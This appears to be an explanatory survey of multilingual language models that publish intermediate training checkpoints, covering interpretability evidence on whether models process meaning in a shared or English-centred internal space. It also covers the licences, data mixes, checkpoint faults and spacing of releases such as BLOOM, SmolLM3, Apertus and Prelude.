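# Open multilingual language models with published training checkpoints, and what interpretability research learns from them

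## What is a training checkpoint, and why do researchers who study multilingual models want one?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in several human languages, all learned in a single training run on a large body of text. A training checkpoint is a copy of the model that its developers save partway through training. Most developers release only the finished model, but a few also publish their checkpoints, sometimes along with the training text. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer) use checkpoints to study when and why a model starts to handle different languages with the same internal mechanisms. Most of this work is on decoder models, the kind behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting what comes next.

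### How a decoder model learns

Before a decoder model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the early research on this subject used Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Such a vocabulary suits English but often suits other languages poorly. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used a set of simple words in its experiments. Every one had its own token in English and Chinese, but only 55% did in French and 13% in Russian.

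The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest Llama-2 has 8,192 numbers in each vector and 80 layers. Each layer adds a correction to the vector at each position, computed from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting vector *h* with a stored vector *u*ₜ for every token *t* in the vocabulary. A closer match gives *t* a higher probability of coming next: P(*t*) ∝ exp(*u*ₜ · *h*). The adjustable numbers used in these operations are the model's weights, and the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion.

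Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this step many times. The text contains whatever mix of languages the developers collected, which is usually lopsided. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, though even the Chinese share comes to 2.6 billion tokens.

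A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's weights, saved to disk at a given training step. Anyone who has the file can load it and run it like the finished model. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a hardware failure, but publishing them is a separate decision, and the files are large. One early set, the University of Washington's *XLMR Across Time*, has 39 checkpoints of 3 gigabytes each, even though the model is small.

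### The puzzle of transfer

Nothing in this procedure marks *fleur* and *flower* as having the same meaning. Some developers do add translated sentences to the training text, as Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Meanings Meet* for EuroLLM, a model for mainly European languages. But models that received few translations or none still show cross-lingual transfer, which means that training on one language improves them in another. For instance, if developers train a model to follow instructions and safety rules in English only, the training carries over to other languages. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, take this old observation as a hint that the languages share something inside the model.

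A shared representation is an internal state or component that serves the same meaning or grammar in more than one language. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, treat it as established that such representations form without explicit instruction to align the languages. Researchers still disagree about why they form. Proposed causes include similar word order, the fact that all languages pass through the same weights, and the imbalance of the training data.

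According to a common account, the finished model works in three stages. The early layers map the input language into a space shared across languages, the middle layers process the meaning there, and the late layers map the result into the output language.

Wendler and colleagues found the best-known evidence for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the vector from an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. They gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth, "fleur", without a translation. The model answered correctly with 花, but in the middle layers the lens returned "flower". Over many such prompts in the 80-layer model, the first 40 layers gave no usable prediction because probability was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. The English word was more probable than the Chinese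 one from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, also observed models shifting into English and back out, and tested this by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what stops working. They switched off neurons, which they define as single rows or columns of a weight matrix, though the word usually means a single unit within a layer. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changed its layer's output on every document they tried in that language. Such neurons made up about 0.13% of the total. Without them, the average score of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for summarising text in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Zeroing the same number of randomly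 chosen neurons did not change the score.

Zhao and colleagues then tested each stage of the model separately. Turning off the language-specific neurons in the early layers lowered Vicuna's score on a reading test by 7.9 points in languages other than English and by half a point in English, as one would expect if those layers convert foreign text into a common form. The results for the middle layers are harder to interpret. Ablating neurons there lowered scores by 15.9 points in English and 15.3 in the other languages, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model solves the task in English. But the losses would also be equal if those neurons served every language rather than English in particular. In Mistral, the other model they tested, the losses were smaller and less equal, at 3.9 points in English and 8.7 in the other languages.

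### Is the shared space English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, conclude that they largely do. They considered whether models operate in a space centred on English (or whatever language dominated pretraining), a language-neutral space, or a space that depends on the input language. They had four large models write 720 sentences each and checked, for each word, whether the logit lens showed its English equivalent in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four, and for 41% of those from Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. It appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for articles and prepositions, at least in Aya and Llama-3.1.

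In their second test, they intervened on the model with steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's internal state to push the output toward a topic, such as animals. Even when the output was French or Dutch, vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. If the model's internal space were neutral between languages, the language used to compute the vector should hardly have mattered.

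Wendler and colleagues had been more cautious about similar data. They found that only a small part of each middle-layer vector lay in directions that affect the choice of the next token. The logit lens can return only tokens from the vocabulary, so it misses the rest. They concluded that Llama-2 works with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to others because so much of the training data was English. On this view, "flower" is the nearest label for the concept. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends the idea beyond language. It proposes that inputs with similar meanings sit near each other in the middle layers, even when one is an image or audio, and that the readable labels come from the dominant training language.

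Models trained on different data give different labels, as we would expect if the labels follow the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with LLM-jp, a model trained on equal parts of English and Japanese. When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones, the lens showed almost no English in its middle layers. It showed more Japanese than English when the model had to produce Chinese, and more English than Japanese when it had to produce French. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that Chinese was the main inner language of a Llama model adapted to Chinese.

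Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, removed English from the training data. They used controlled training runs, in which researchers train models from scratch that differ in one chosen factor, here the language mix. They examined the models with learned sparse features. To find these, a second network learns to reconstruct what the model computes from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern is a feature, and many respond to something one can name, such as smallness or French text. In a 12-layer model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese in equal parts, features in the middle layers responded to several languages and those in the layers at either end responded to fewer, as in the models trained with English. A shared middle stage therefore does not need English, though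 it may need depth, since the team's 4-layer models did not show the pattern.

A lens or a feature count shows what a researcher can read from a model's internal state, but activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses that information. The researcher copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and watches how the output changes. Dumas and colleagues ran Llama-2 on one prompt that asked for the German word for "book" in Italian and another that asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese, then copied the vector at the last token from the book prompt into the lemon prompt. Copying it in the early layers had no effect. Around layers 12 to 16, the model answered "limone" (Italian for lemon), and in later layers it answered "libro" (Italian for book). The output language and the concept had entered at different depths, and one could change without the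 other. Researchers have since used their follow-up method, which patches in a concept averaged over several languages, to study checkpoints.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied features in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model uses the same core features for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. In the full study, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers replaced the features that track the prompt's language, and the answer changed language but was still an antonym of "small". The shared features contributed more directly to English output words, while other languages relied more on an additional, language-specific step. The researchers call English the default output of a multilingual representation, which is close to Wendler's view.

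Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same internal vectors with several methods and got different results. The plain logit lens gave English the most weight. A tuned lens, which first learns to convert each layer's vectors into the form that the last layer uses, gave more weight to the language of the task. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because its training would erase any English stage. A third method, which ignores the vocabulary and compares each vector with the typical vectors of each language, also found less English than the plain lens. We have no ground truth for deciding which method is right. The case for a shared middle stage is therefore much stronger than the case for an English one, because interventions support it and it holds when the training mix changes, while the amount of English found depends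 on the model and the method used to measure it.

### What a finished model hides

Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished models, and researchers cannot tell from a finished model the order in which its parts arose. Suppose a model can both repeat a French word and translate it into English. It may have learned to copy first and translate later, or the reverse. If both orders lead to the same weights, no test of those weights can distinguish them, because every lens, patch or ablation acts on the weights as they are now. With checkpoints, researchers can easily find the order by running the same prompts through each saved copy and noting when each ability appears.

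Körner and colleagues studied 26 checkpoints of a small EuroLLM model. The model consistently copied English words by the second checkpoint, while its translation kept improving into the last phase of training. Early on, it tended to copy a word even when the prompt called for a translation. Because copying came first, it can't have arisen from translation, but this order doesn't prove that copying helped translation develop.

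The shared space raises the same difficulty. It may have formed as separate French, Chinese and English representations gradually merged, or the languages may have shared it from early in training. The three-stage picture of a finished model is consistent with both explanations.

The first large study to follow a multilingual model through pretraining was *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022). Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer retrained XLM-R, one of the most popular encoder models, on its original data in 100 languages. Encoder models read a whole passage at once and learn to fill in masked tokens instead of continuing the text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 50,000 steps up to 1.5 million. The University of Washington hosts the 39 checkpoints.

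They mainly used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a frozen model. If a probe succeeds, the vectors carry that information, though the model may not use it. To measure cross-lingual transfer, they trained a probe on one language and tested it on another.

The model learned skills within a language early. In every language, it took at most 20,000 training steps to reach 98% of its best score at identifying which words in a sentence depend on each other grammatically. Transfer between languages took longer, and its timing varied between language pairs. On average, a pair reached 98% of its best score at 115,000 steps on the same task and at 274,000 steps on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Within single languages, the model nearly always learned simple grammar before inference, but only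 about a fifth of the language pairs followed the expected order.

Grammatical information appeared first in the upper layers and moved down as training went on. The final layer got worse at many tasks, even though the model kept improving at its training task in every language. On labelling grammatical relations, the best inner layer ended up 7.6 percentage points ahead of the last one. Someone who had only the finished XLM-R would find the information in the lower layers and could reasonably, but wrongly, suppose that it had formed there.

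Blevins and colleagues followed a single training run, with a smaller batch size than the original XLM-R, and the annotated text they used for probing was heavily skewed toward Indo-European languages. They had to train the model themselves to get the checkpoints. This took 64 graphics processors for a model with 270 million parameters, about 1/260 the size of the largest Llama-2.

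## Which multilingual model families publish checkpoints and training data?

Blevins and colleagues had to retrain XLM-R to see how it developed. Researchers studying decoder models can often avoid retraining because several developers have published checkpoints from their training runs. These developers differ in what else they publish and in the condition of their files.

Most models that anyone can download are open-weight models: the developer releases the finished weights and little else. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but Holmström and colleagues note that the exact proportions are undisclosed. The developers of a fully open model also release the training data, the code and the recipe. In principle, anyone could then repeat the run and save as many checkpoints as they liked. In practice, few universities can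 afford to. Even SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, occupied 384 H100 graphics processors for 24 days, according to the release announcement, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. (Hugging Face is the company that runs the main website for sharing models.)

The table lists multilingual model families whose developers have published checkpoints and at least documented the training data. The last row gives the English-centred Olmo models for comparison. Sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters.

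| Model | Sizes | Languages | Training tokens | English share | Checkpoints | Training data | Licence and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B, 176B | 46 | about 350 billion | about 30% | 4 to 8 usable ones for each smaller size; 21 for 176B | ROOTS corpus, with a data card for each source | RAIL licence, which forbids certain uses |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3B | 6 main languages, some data in 3 more | 11.2 trillion | no exact figure; about 12% is multilingual web text | 118 from three pretraining stages, 10 from long-context training | public datasets | Apache 2.0 |
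| Apertus 1.0 (September 2025) | 8B, 70B | 1,811 | 15 trillion | just over half | on branches of each model's repository | scripts that rebuild the corpus from public datasets | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | 8B, 70B | starts from Apertus 1.0 | 4 trillion more (8B), 2 trillion more (70B), including images and audio | starts from Apertus 1.0 | major ones on branches; one repository per post-training stage | public list of datasets and versions | Apache 2.0; gated download |
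| Prelude (December 2026) | 9B | 35 | about 10 trillion | 80% together with code and mathematics | on branches, plus copies from before and after the final phase | available except for the final phase | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 2 and 3 | 1B to 32B | mainly English | several trillion | large majority | available | available | Apache 2.0 |

A model trained on a smaller share of English can still have seen less text in other languages, because training sets differ in size. About 70% of BLOOM's data was not English, which comes to at most 245 billion tokens. Multilingual web text made up only about 12% of SmolLM3's mix, but that is more than 1.3 trillion tokens. By the same rough calculation, Prelude trained on about 2 trillion tokens in languages other than English, and Apertus 1.0 on about 6 trillion.

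Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. It is of little use for studying how models learn to connect languages, but its complete release lets outside researchers run controlled comparisons that they could not run on Qwen3. For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used Olmo 2's data-loading code to recover the exact token sequences from its first 20,000 training steps. They then trained models on those sequences with the Apertus design and training method. Their 1-billion-parameter model matched Olmo 2's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, after 46% fewer tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model needed 30% fewer. At each size, both models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the text could not explain the difference.

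### BLOOM

BigScience, a research collaboration funded by the French government, Hugging Face and other organisations, trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer near Paris and released it in July 2022. BLOOM comes in six sizes. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) points out that the three smallest share a tokenizer and were trained on the same amount of text, around 341 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore compare training histories across these sizes with few other differences between the models.

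The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters, and its full set of checkpoints is impractically large for most laboratories. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022) lists 21 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps up to step 90,000 and three more by step 93,000. The finished model is from step 95,000. One copy of the weights takes up 329 gigabytes (BigScience, 2022), so the full set comes to about 7 terabytes.

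Researchers therefore mostly work with the five smaller models. BigScience published eight checkpoints for each, 40 in all, but Holmström and colleagues found five pairs of byte-for-byte identical files labeled with different training steps. In the 560M model, for example, the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are the same. Holmström's team could not tell which label in each pair was right, so they discarded both files. This left six checkpoints for the 560M, 3B and 7.1B models, eight for the 1.1B model and four for the 1.7B model. Those last four run from step 50,000 to step 200,000, so studies of the 1.7B model miss the beginning of training.

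*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* had already counted six, eight and four valid checkpoints for the three smallest BLOOM models. On the discussion page of BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate*, a user had also suspected a fault in the copies from steps 500,000 and 600,000. The copy from step 500,000 belongs to one of the identical pairs, but Holmström and colleagues kept the one from step 600,000. A result that doesn't change between two steps may come from duplicate files, so anyone using BLOOM should compare the files before interpreting it.

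BLOOM's training data is spread very unevenly across its 46 languages. According to BigScience, the 21 African languages of the Niger-Congo family are nearly half of the model's languages but together make up about 0.035% of the data, and Swahili accounts for more than half of that. The smallest, Chi Tumbuka, has 0.00002%, or about 320 kilobytes of the 1.6 terabytes of text, which is less than a typical novel. The 13 Indic languages together make up about 2%. A study that averages over all of BLOOM's languages therefore includes some that the model had very little text to learn from.

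BigScience documents each source in ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, in a separate data card. It released BLOOM under its own Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which allows research but forbids a list of uses, including harassment and surveillance without consent. BLOOM was trained on very little text by current standards, about a fortieth as much as Apertus. Holmström and colleagues still included it in their comparison, partly because other researchers had used it to test a measure of sharing between languages.

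### SmolLM3

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025. Its main languages are English, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese, and its training data also includes some Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and its published checkpoints are much more closely spaced than BLOOM's.

Hugging Face released a SmolLM3 checkpoint for every 40,000 steps of pretraining, or 94.4 billion tokens, according to *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*. Pretraining had three stages, each with a different mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The release includes 86 checkpoints from the first stage, 19 from the second and 13 from the third, along with the configuration file for each stage. Ten more come from later training that trained the model to handle long documents. The rest come from post-training, which turns a text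 predictor into an assistant, with one checkpoint for each phase.

Researchers can use a history of this kind to test whether a change in the data altered how the model represents languages. Holmström and colleagues, for instance, used 29 of the 118 pretraining checkpoints, with some from each stage. The third stage is a poor test because the learning rate began to fall at nearly the same time as the data changed, so either could explain a change in the model's internal states. That stage began at step 4.2 million of 4.72 million, and Hugging Face reduced the learning rate to zero over the last 10% of training. The switch from the first stage to the second, near step 3.45 million, is a better test because the learning rate was constant before and after it.

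The first checkpoint in the SmolLM3 release comes after 94.4 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the total used to train BLOOM. The model may already have learned a good deal by then, and researchers cannot use this release to study how it did so.

Hugging Face reports that the model was trained only on publicly available datasets, with no commercially licensed data or user data. The Apache 2.0 licence allows practically any use, including commercial use.

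### Apertus 1.0

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, developed Apertus and released version 1.0 in September 2025. The larger model has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each internal vector, the same as the largest Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues found English words in the middle layers of that Llama-2 model. Researchers can look for the same pattern in Apertus and then trace it back through training.

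According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the model's intermediate checkpoints are on branches (parallel versions) of the same online repository as the finished model. For the training data, the developers released scripts that rebuild the corpus from public datasets. This takes more work than downloading the corpus and requires the original datasets to stay online. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads them must also accept a use policy. According to the Swiss AI Initiative, users who accept it agree to protect the two universities against legal claims arising from their use of the model.

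The 1,811 languages come from FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages, and the developers kept them at their natural frequency. Most of these languages have little text on the web, so they contributed little. For 20 languages with plenty of text, the developers used a classifier to keep the most structured and informative third of the pages, and later only the top tenth. The other languages had too little text to filter by quality, so the developers took a random sample of the same proportion, which preserved the balance between languages. They filtered out toxic pages in only nine languages. If the finished model represents languages with more text differently from those with less, the kind of text may be part of the reason, as well as the amount.

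Hernández-Cano and colleagues report a non-English share of about 40%. According to their token counts for each dataset, multilingual web text made up 41% of the data in the first stage and 33% in the last, mainly because code and mathematics took up more of the later mixtures. If a language's scores drop late in training, the cause could therefore be that the language made up a smaller share of the data.

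The two sizes also trained on different data mixtures. The 70B model went through five data stages, with switches after 5, 9, 12 and 13.5 trillion tokens. The 8B model skipped the second stage and stayed on the first mixture until 7 trillion. The developers doubled the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, at different points in the two runs. So a researcher who compares the two models' checkpoints at 6 trillion tokens is comparing models that differ in both size and data history. BLOOM's smaller models are better for studying the effect of size.

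As in SmolLM3, the final data stage of Apertus began with the cooldown, which started at 13.5 trillion tokens. The 8B model improved as usual when the learning rate fell, but the 70B model showed no clear change in how fast its loss fell and no large jump in its test scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not know why, but their main guess is that they had set the learning rate too low, so the model had not finished adapting to the previous data mixture. Results about the cooldown in Apertus 70B may therefore not apply to other large models.

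The training objective was unusual as well. The developers wanted to keep the model from reciting its training text, for reasons of copyright and privacy, and they used a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training scores the model on each token in a passage. Goldfish loss leaves out about one token in 50:

L = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the method skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. The method chooses which tokens to skip using a hash of the preceding 50 tokens, a number that is always the same for the same tokens. If a passage appears many times on the web, the method skips the same tokens each time, so the model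 cannot learn the gaps from another copy. Over the whole run, the method skipped about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

To test Goldfish loss, Apertus's developers planted passages from old books in the first three stages of training, repeating different sets between 1 and 128 times. Goldfish loss suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions. The developers published these passages, so other researchers know exactly how often the model saw each one. But the suppressed recall makes Apertus a poor stand-in for ordinary models in a study of memorisation. If Apertus cannot recite a French passage after seeing its English original many times, for example, the training objective alone might explain the failure. This is less of a problem for studies of grammar or word meaning, since the model learned from 98% of tokens in the normal way.

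The corpus excludes pages from websites that used a robots.txt file to ask AI companies not to collect them. The developers checked these files in January 2025 and also removed pages from the same sites that others had collected in earlier years. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The developers also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers in the English and multilingual web text.

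### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 14 October 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team continued training the two earlier models on a mix of text, images and audio. They trained the 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70B model on another 2 trillion.

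The model processes images and sound as tokens, like text. The developers extended its vocabulary from 131,072 entries to 266,440, mostly with codes for pieces of images, and trained the model to predict these codes. They trained it first on images and recordings on their own, then on images and recordings paired with text. The released models accept text, images and sound but output only text.

Training started from Apertus 1.0, so researchers need that older release to study how the model first developed representations shared across languages. They can use the new checkpoints to test whether those representations change as the model learns to handle images and speech. The Semantic Hub Hypothesis predicts that languages, images and speech will share representations in the middle layers, and researchers have so far tested it mainly on finished models. The order of training helps because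 any link between an image and a word that appeared before the model trained on paired images and text would be hard to attribute to captions.

The major intermediate checkpoints are on branches of the two final models' repositories, and each stage of post-training has its own repository. Users have to log in and accept a policy before downloading anything, which also lets the developers contact them about updates. The same requirements apply to *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion by a third party, and users who meet them get access automatically. This version also runs in standard software, which may suit researchers who don't need images or audio. Xu and colleagues list every training dataset with its version and licence.

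### Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released its first official model in December 2026. The announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, describes a 36-layer model trained on about 10 trillion tokens on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. It gives the number of languages as 35, while the project page gives 36. The count depends partly on what is treated as a separate language. The training mix has 41 labels because the developers labeled some varieties separately, such as Latgalian and standard Latvian, and the two written forms of Norwegian.

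English, code and mathematics make up about 80% of the mix, and other languages make up the remaining 20%. Prelude is close in size to Apertus 8B but has a much smaller share of text in other languages. The two models also differ in tokenizer, architecture, data filtering and number of tokens, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the English share, but it could suggest what to test in a controlled training run.

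The developers saved the model every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, and put each published checkpoint on its own branch. While training was still under way, OpenEuroLLM recommended these checkpoints for studying how a model learns its languages. Each comes with the model's continuations of four unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", in 36 languages. The developers adapted the sentences to each language instead of translating them word for word. The storytelling prompt, for instance, uses each language's own fairy-tale opening. They included these samples as a quick check that a checkpoint works. Four sentences are far too few to measure ability, but a researcher can use them to decide where in training to start a proper test.

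The learning rate was constant for the first 80% of the run and fell over the last 20%. OpenEuroLLM released checkpoints from before and after this decay. It has published the training data for the constant phase but is still preparing the data for the decay phase. Researchers can see how the model changed over roughly the last 2 trillion tokens, but they can't yet match the changes to the training text. The code, settings and training logs are public too, all under Apache 2.0.

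Prelude has had no instruction or safety training, so it continues text rather than holding a conversation. This suits research on pretraining, since no later training has altered the model. The consortium plans a conversational version and a 32-billion-parameter model. It had already published 38 single-language models with checkpoints, announced in OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025).

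### Translated text in the training mix

Researchers study checkpoints partly to find out whether languages come to share representations without translated text to connect them. If a model's developers state in the release notes when they added translated text, researchers can tell whether a given checkpoint is suitable for this.

Apertus 1.0 is well suited to testing whether languages come to share representations without translation datasets. Its developers added no collections of translated sentences for the first 13.5 trillion tokens. The final stage added Europarl, which contains the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, and ParaDocs, a collection of translated documents. Together they made up less than 1% of that stage's data pool. Some ordinary web pages contain translations, so the earlier checkpoints were still trained on some translated text. But if two languages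 already share a representation at 12 trillion tokens, the translation datasets cannot be the cause.

By contrast, EuroLLM's developers included translations in the training data. *EuroLLM-22B*, the technical report on their largest model, describes a basic mix that includes pairs of sentences in English and another language, with whole translated documents added in the second and third phases. These direct examples are an obvious possible explanation for EuroLLM's ability to translate.

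Prelude is harder to classify because its sources include a collection called MultiSynt/MT, and MT usually stands for machine translation. If the collection contains the same English documents in several languages, the model will have been trained on the same content repeatedly, even if no document appeared beside its translation. Anyone using Prelude to study what a model shares across languages without translated training data would need to examine that collection first.

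### Partial releases

Körner and colleagues studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B that were not available to download, so one of the model's developers gave them the files. Such an arrangement can produce good research, but other people can't readily rerun the analysis, apply a newer method to the same checkpoints, or look for faults in the files. The BLOOM checkpoints show that developers can miss such faults.

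*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) announces the finished 22-billion-parameter model in two versions, improved 9-billion-parameter models, the training code and a dataset called EuroWeb, but its list of releases contains no intermediate checkpoints. EuroWeb holds the multilingual web text that the 22B model trained on, sorted by quality into three tiers, one for each phase of training. It is useful for studying the 22B model, but the 1.7B checkpoints were trained on a different corpus. A researcher who wanted to connect Körner's findings to particular training texts would need the developers' help with both the data and the weights.

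*Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) describes a European model trained on 4 trillion tokens in the 24 official languages of the European Union, with English making up 41.7%. After 2.85 trillion tokens, the team split the run in two. One copy continued on the original mix up to 3 trillion tokens, while the other trained only on educational web pages in English. The English-only copy scored better across the European languages on every test except one of common sense, where the two were about equal. It would be especially interesting to study how the two copies changed internally after the split.

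This is an unusually well-controlled example of cross-lingual transfer because both copies started from the same weights. Test scores alone don't show what changed inside the model. The English pages may have improved knowledge that all the languages draw on, or they may have made the model better at exam-style questions. Researchers could investigate this with lenses and patching if they had both copies, but Ali and colleagues announce only the finished base model and its instruction-trained version.

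TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that English makes up about 20% of its 2 trillion training tokens, compared with roughly 50% for EuroLLM. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times and changed the balance between languages during training. The languages had equal shares for the first 150 billion tokens, shares closer to the amounts of text available for the next 1.35 trillion, and equal shares again for the last 500 billion.

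Checkpoints from before and after each of those two switches would show whether languages draw closer together or further apart when their shares of the training data change within a single run. The model also improves as training goes on, which could account for some of the change, but a change that reversed when the balance was restored would be hard to explain in any other way. Tilde has released the model under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. Bergmanis and colleagues describe it as open-weight, which by itself implies access only to the final weights and not to the earlier checkpoints this test needs.

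## How closely spaced must checkpoints be, and what must come with them?

A researcher can date a change in a model only to the interval between the last checkpoint without it and the first checkpoint with it. To tell which of two changes came first, they need at least one checkpoint saved between the two changes. Closer spacing gives more precise answers, but every checkpoint takes up disk space and has to go through the same tests as the others.

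### The arithmetic for Prelude

OpenEuroLLM saved Prelude, the European 9-billion-parameter model, every 2,400 training steps. Each step used a batch of 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 8,388,608 tokens, so the checkpoints are 20.1 billion tokens apart. The run lasted 1,192,093 steps, long enough for 496 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint's weights take up 18.19 gigabytes, and a full set takes up about 9 terabytes.

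That is the number of saves, and fewer checkpoints may have been published. Neither the model card nor the December announcement gives the number published. The checkpoints published during training all came from the first four-fifths of the run. Anyone planning a study around particular iterations should first check the repository's list of branches.

Even a complete set of Prelude checkpoints would leave out the first 20 billion tokens, when the model may change a lot. For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved it 200 times, once every 185 million tokens. At about 11 billion tokens, the model first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. If Prelude reached this point at the same token count, it did so before its first save. Saving Prelude every 185 million tokens for the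 whole run would have produced about 54,000 files, or close to 1,000 terabytes.

But token counts do not carry over directly from one model to another. The smaller model updated its weights about every 370,000 tokens, so after 11 billion tokens it had made some 30,000 updates, while Prelude had made only about 1,300. If the number of updates determined when a model begins to translate, Prelude would begin at about 250 billion tokens, around the twelfth save.

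Counting the text in each language gives a third estimate. At 11 billion tokens, the smaller model had been trained on about 690 million tokens in each language other than English. Prelude's 34 other languages make up 20% of its training text, so on average each would reach 690 million tokens when the total was about 117 billion, near the sixth save. We have no good reason to trust any of the three estimates. Updates from larger batches are less noisy, so a model may need fewer of them, and larger models tend to learn more from each token. Körner and colleagues don't claim that their own date is universal, since different training data or a different list of test words could shift it.

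The table gives the spacing for several models in both units. Researchers can convert between them only if the developers publish the batch size.

| Model | Tokens between checkpoints | Updates between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-language 1.7B model | 185 million | 500 |
| Olmo 2 1B, early-training set | 2.1 billion | 1,000 |
| Prelude 9B, as saved | 20.1 billion | 2,400 |
| Olmo 2 1B, original run (early part) | 21 billion | 10,000 |
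| SmolLM3 3B | 94.4 billion | 40,000 |

### Even and logarithmic spacing

Most developers save checkpoints at even intervals, which are coarsest, relative to the training so far, at the start. Researchers can date an event between Prelude's first and second checkpoints only to within a factor of two, but they can date one between the 400th and 401st to within a quarter of a percent. Models usually change fastest early on, so most of the checkpoints cover the period when the model changes least.

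With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint's iteration number is a fixed multiple of the previous one (*t*ₖ = *t*₀*r*ᵏ). If Prelude's developers had saved at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they would have needed only 21 files, or 382 gigabytes, to reach iteration 1,048,576. But this scheme leaves large gaps late in training. There would be no checkpoint between iterations 524,288 and 1,048,576, a stretch of 4.4 trillion tokens during which the learning rate begins to fall.

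Saving checkpoints often early in training and less often later works better. Blevins and colleagues did this with XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints, whereas keeping the early interval throughout would have produced 300. For Prelude, adding saves at iterations 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048 to the regular schedule would have filled the gap before the first save with 12 more files, using 2.4% more storage.

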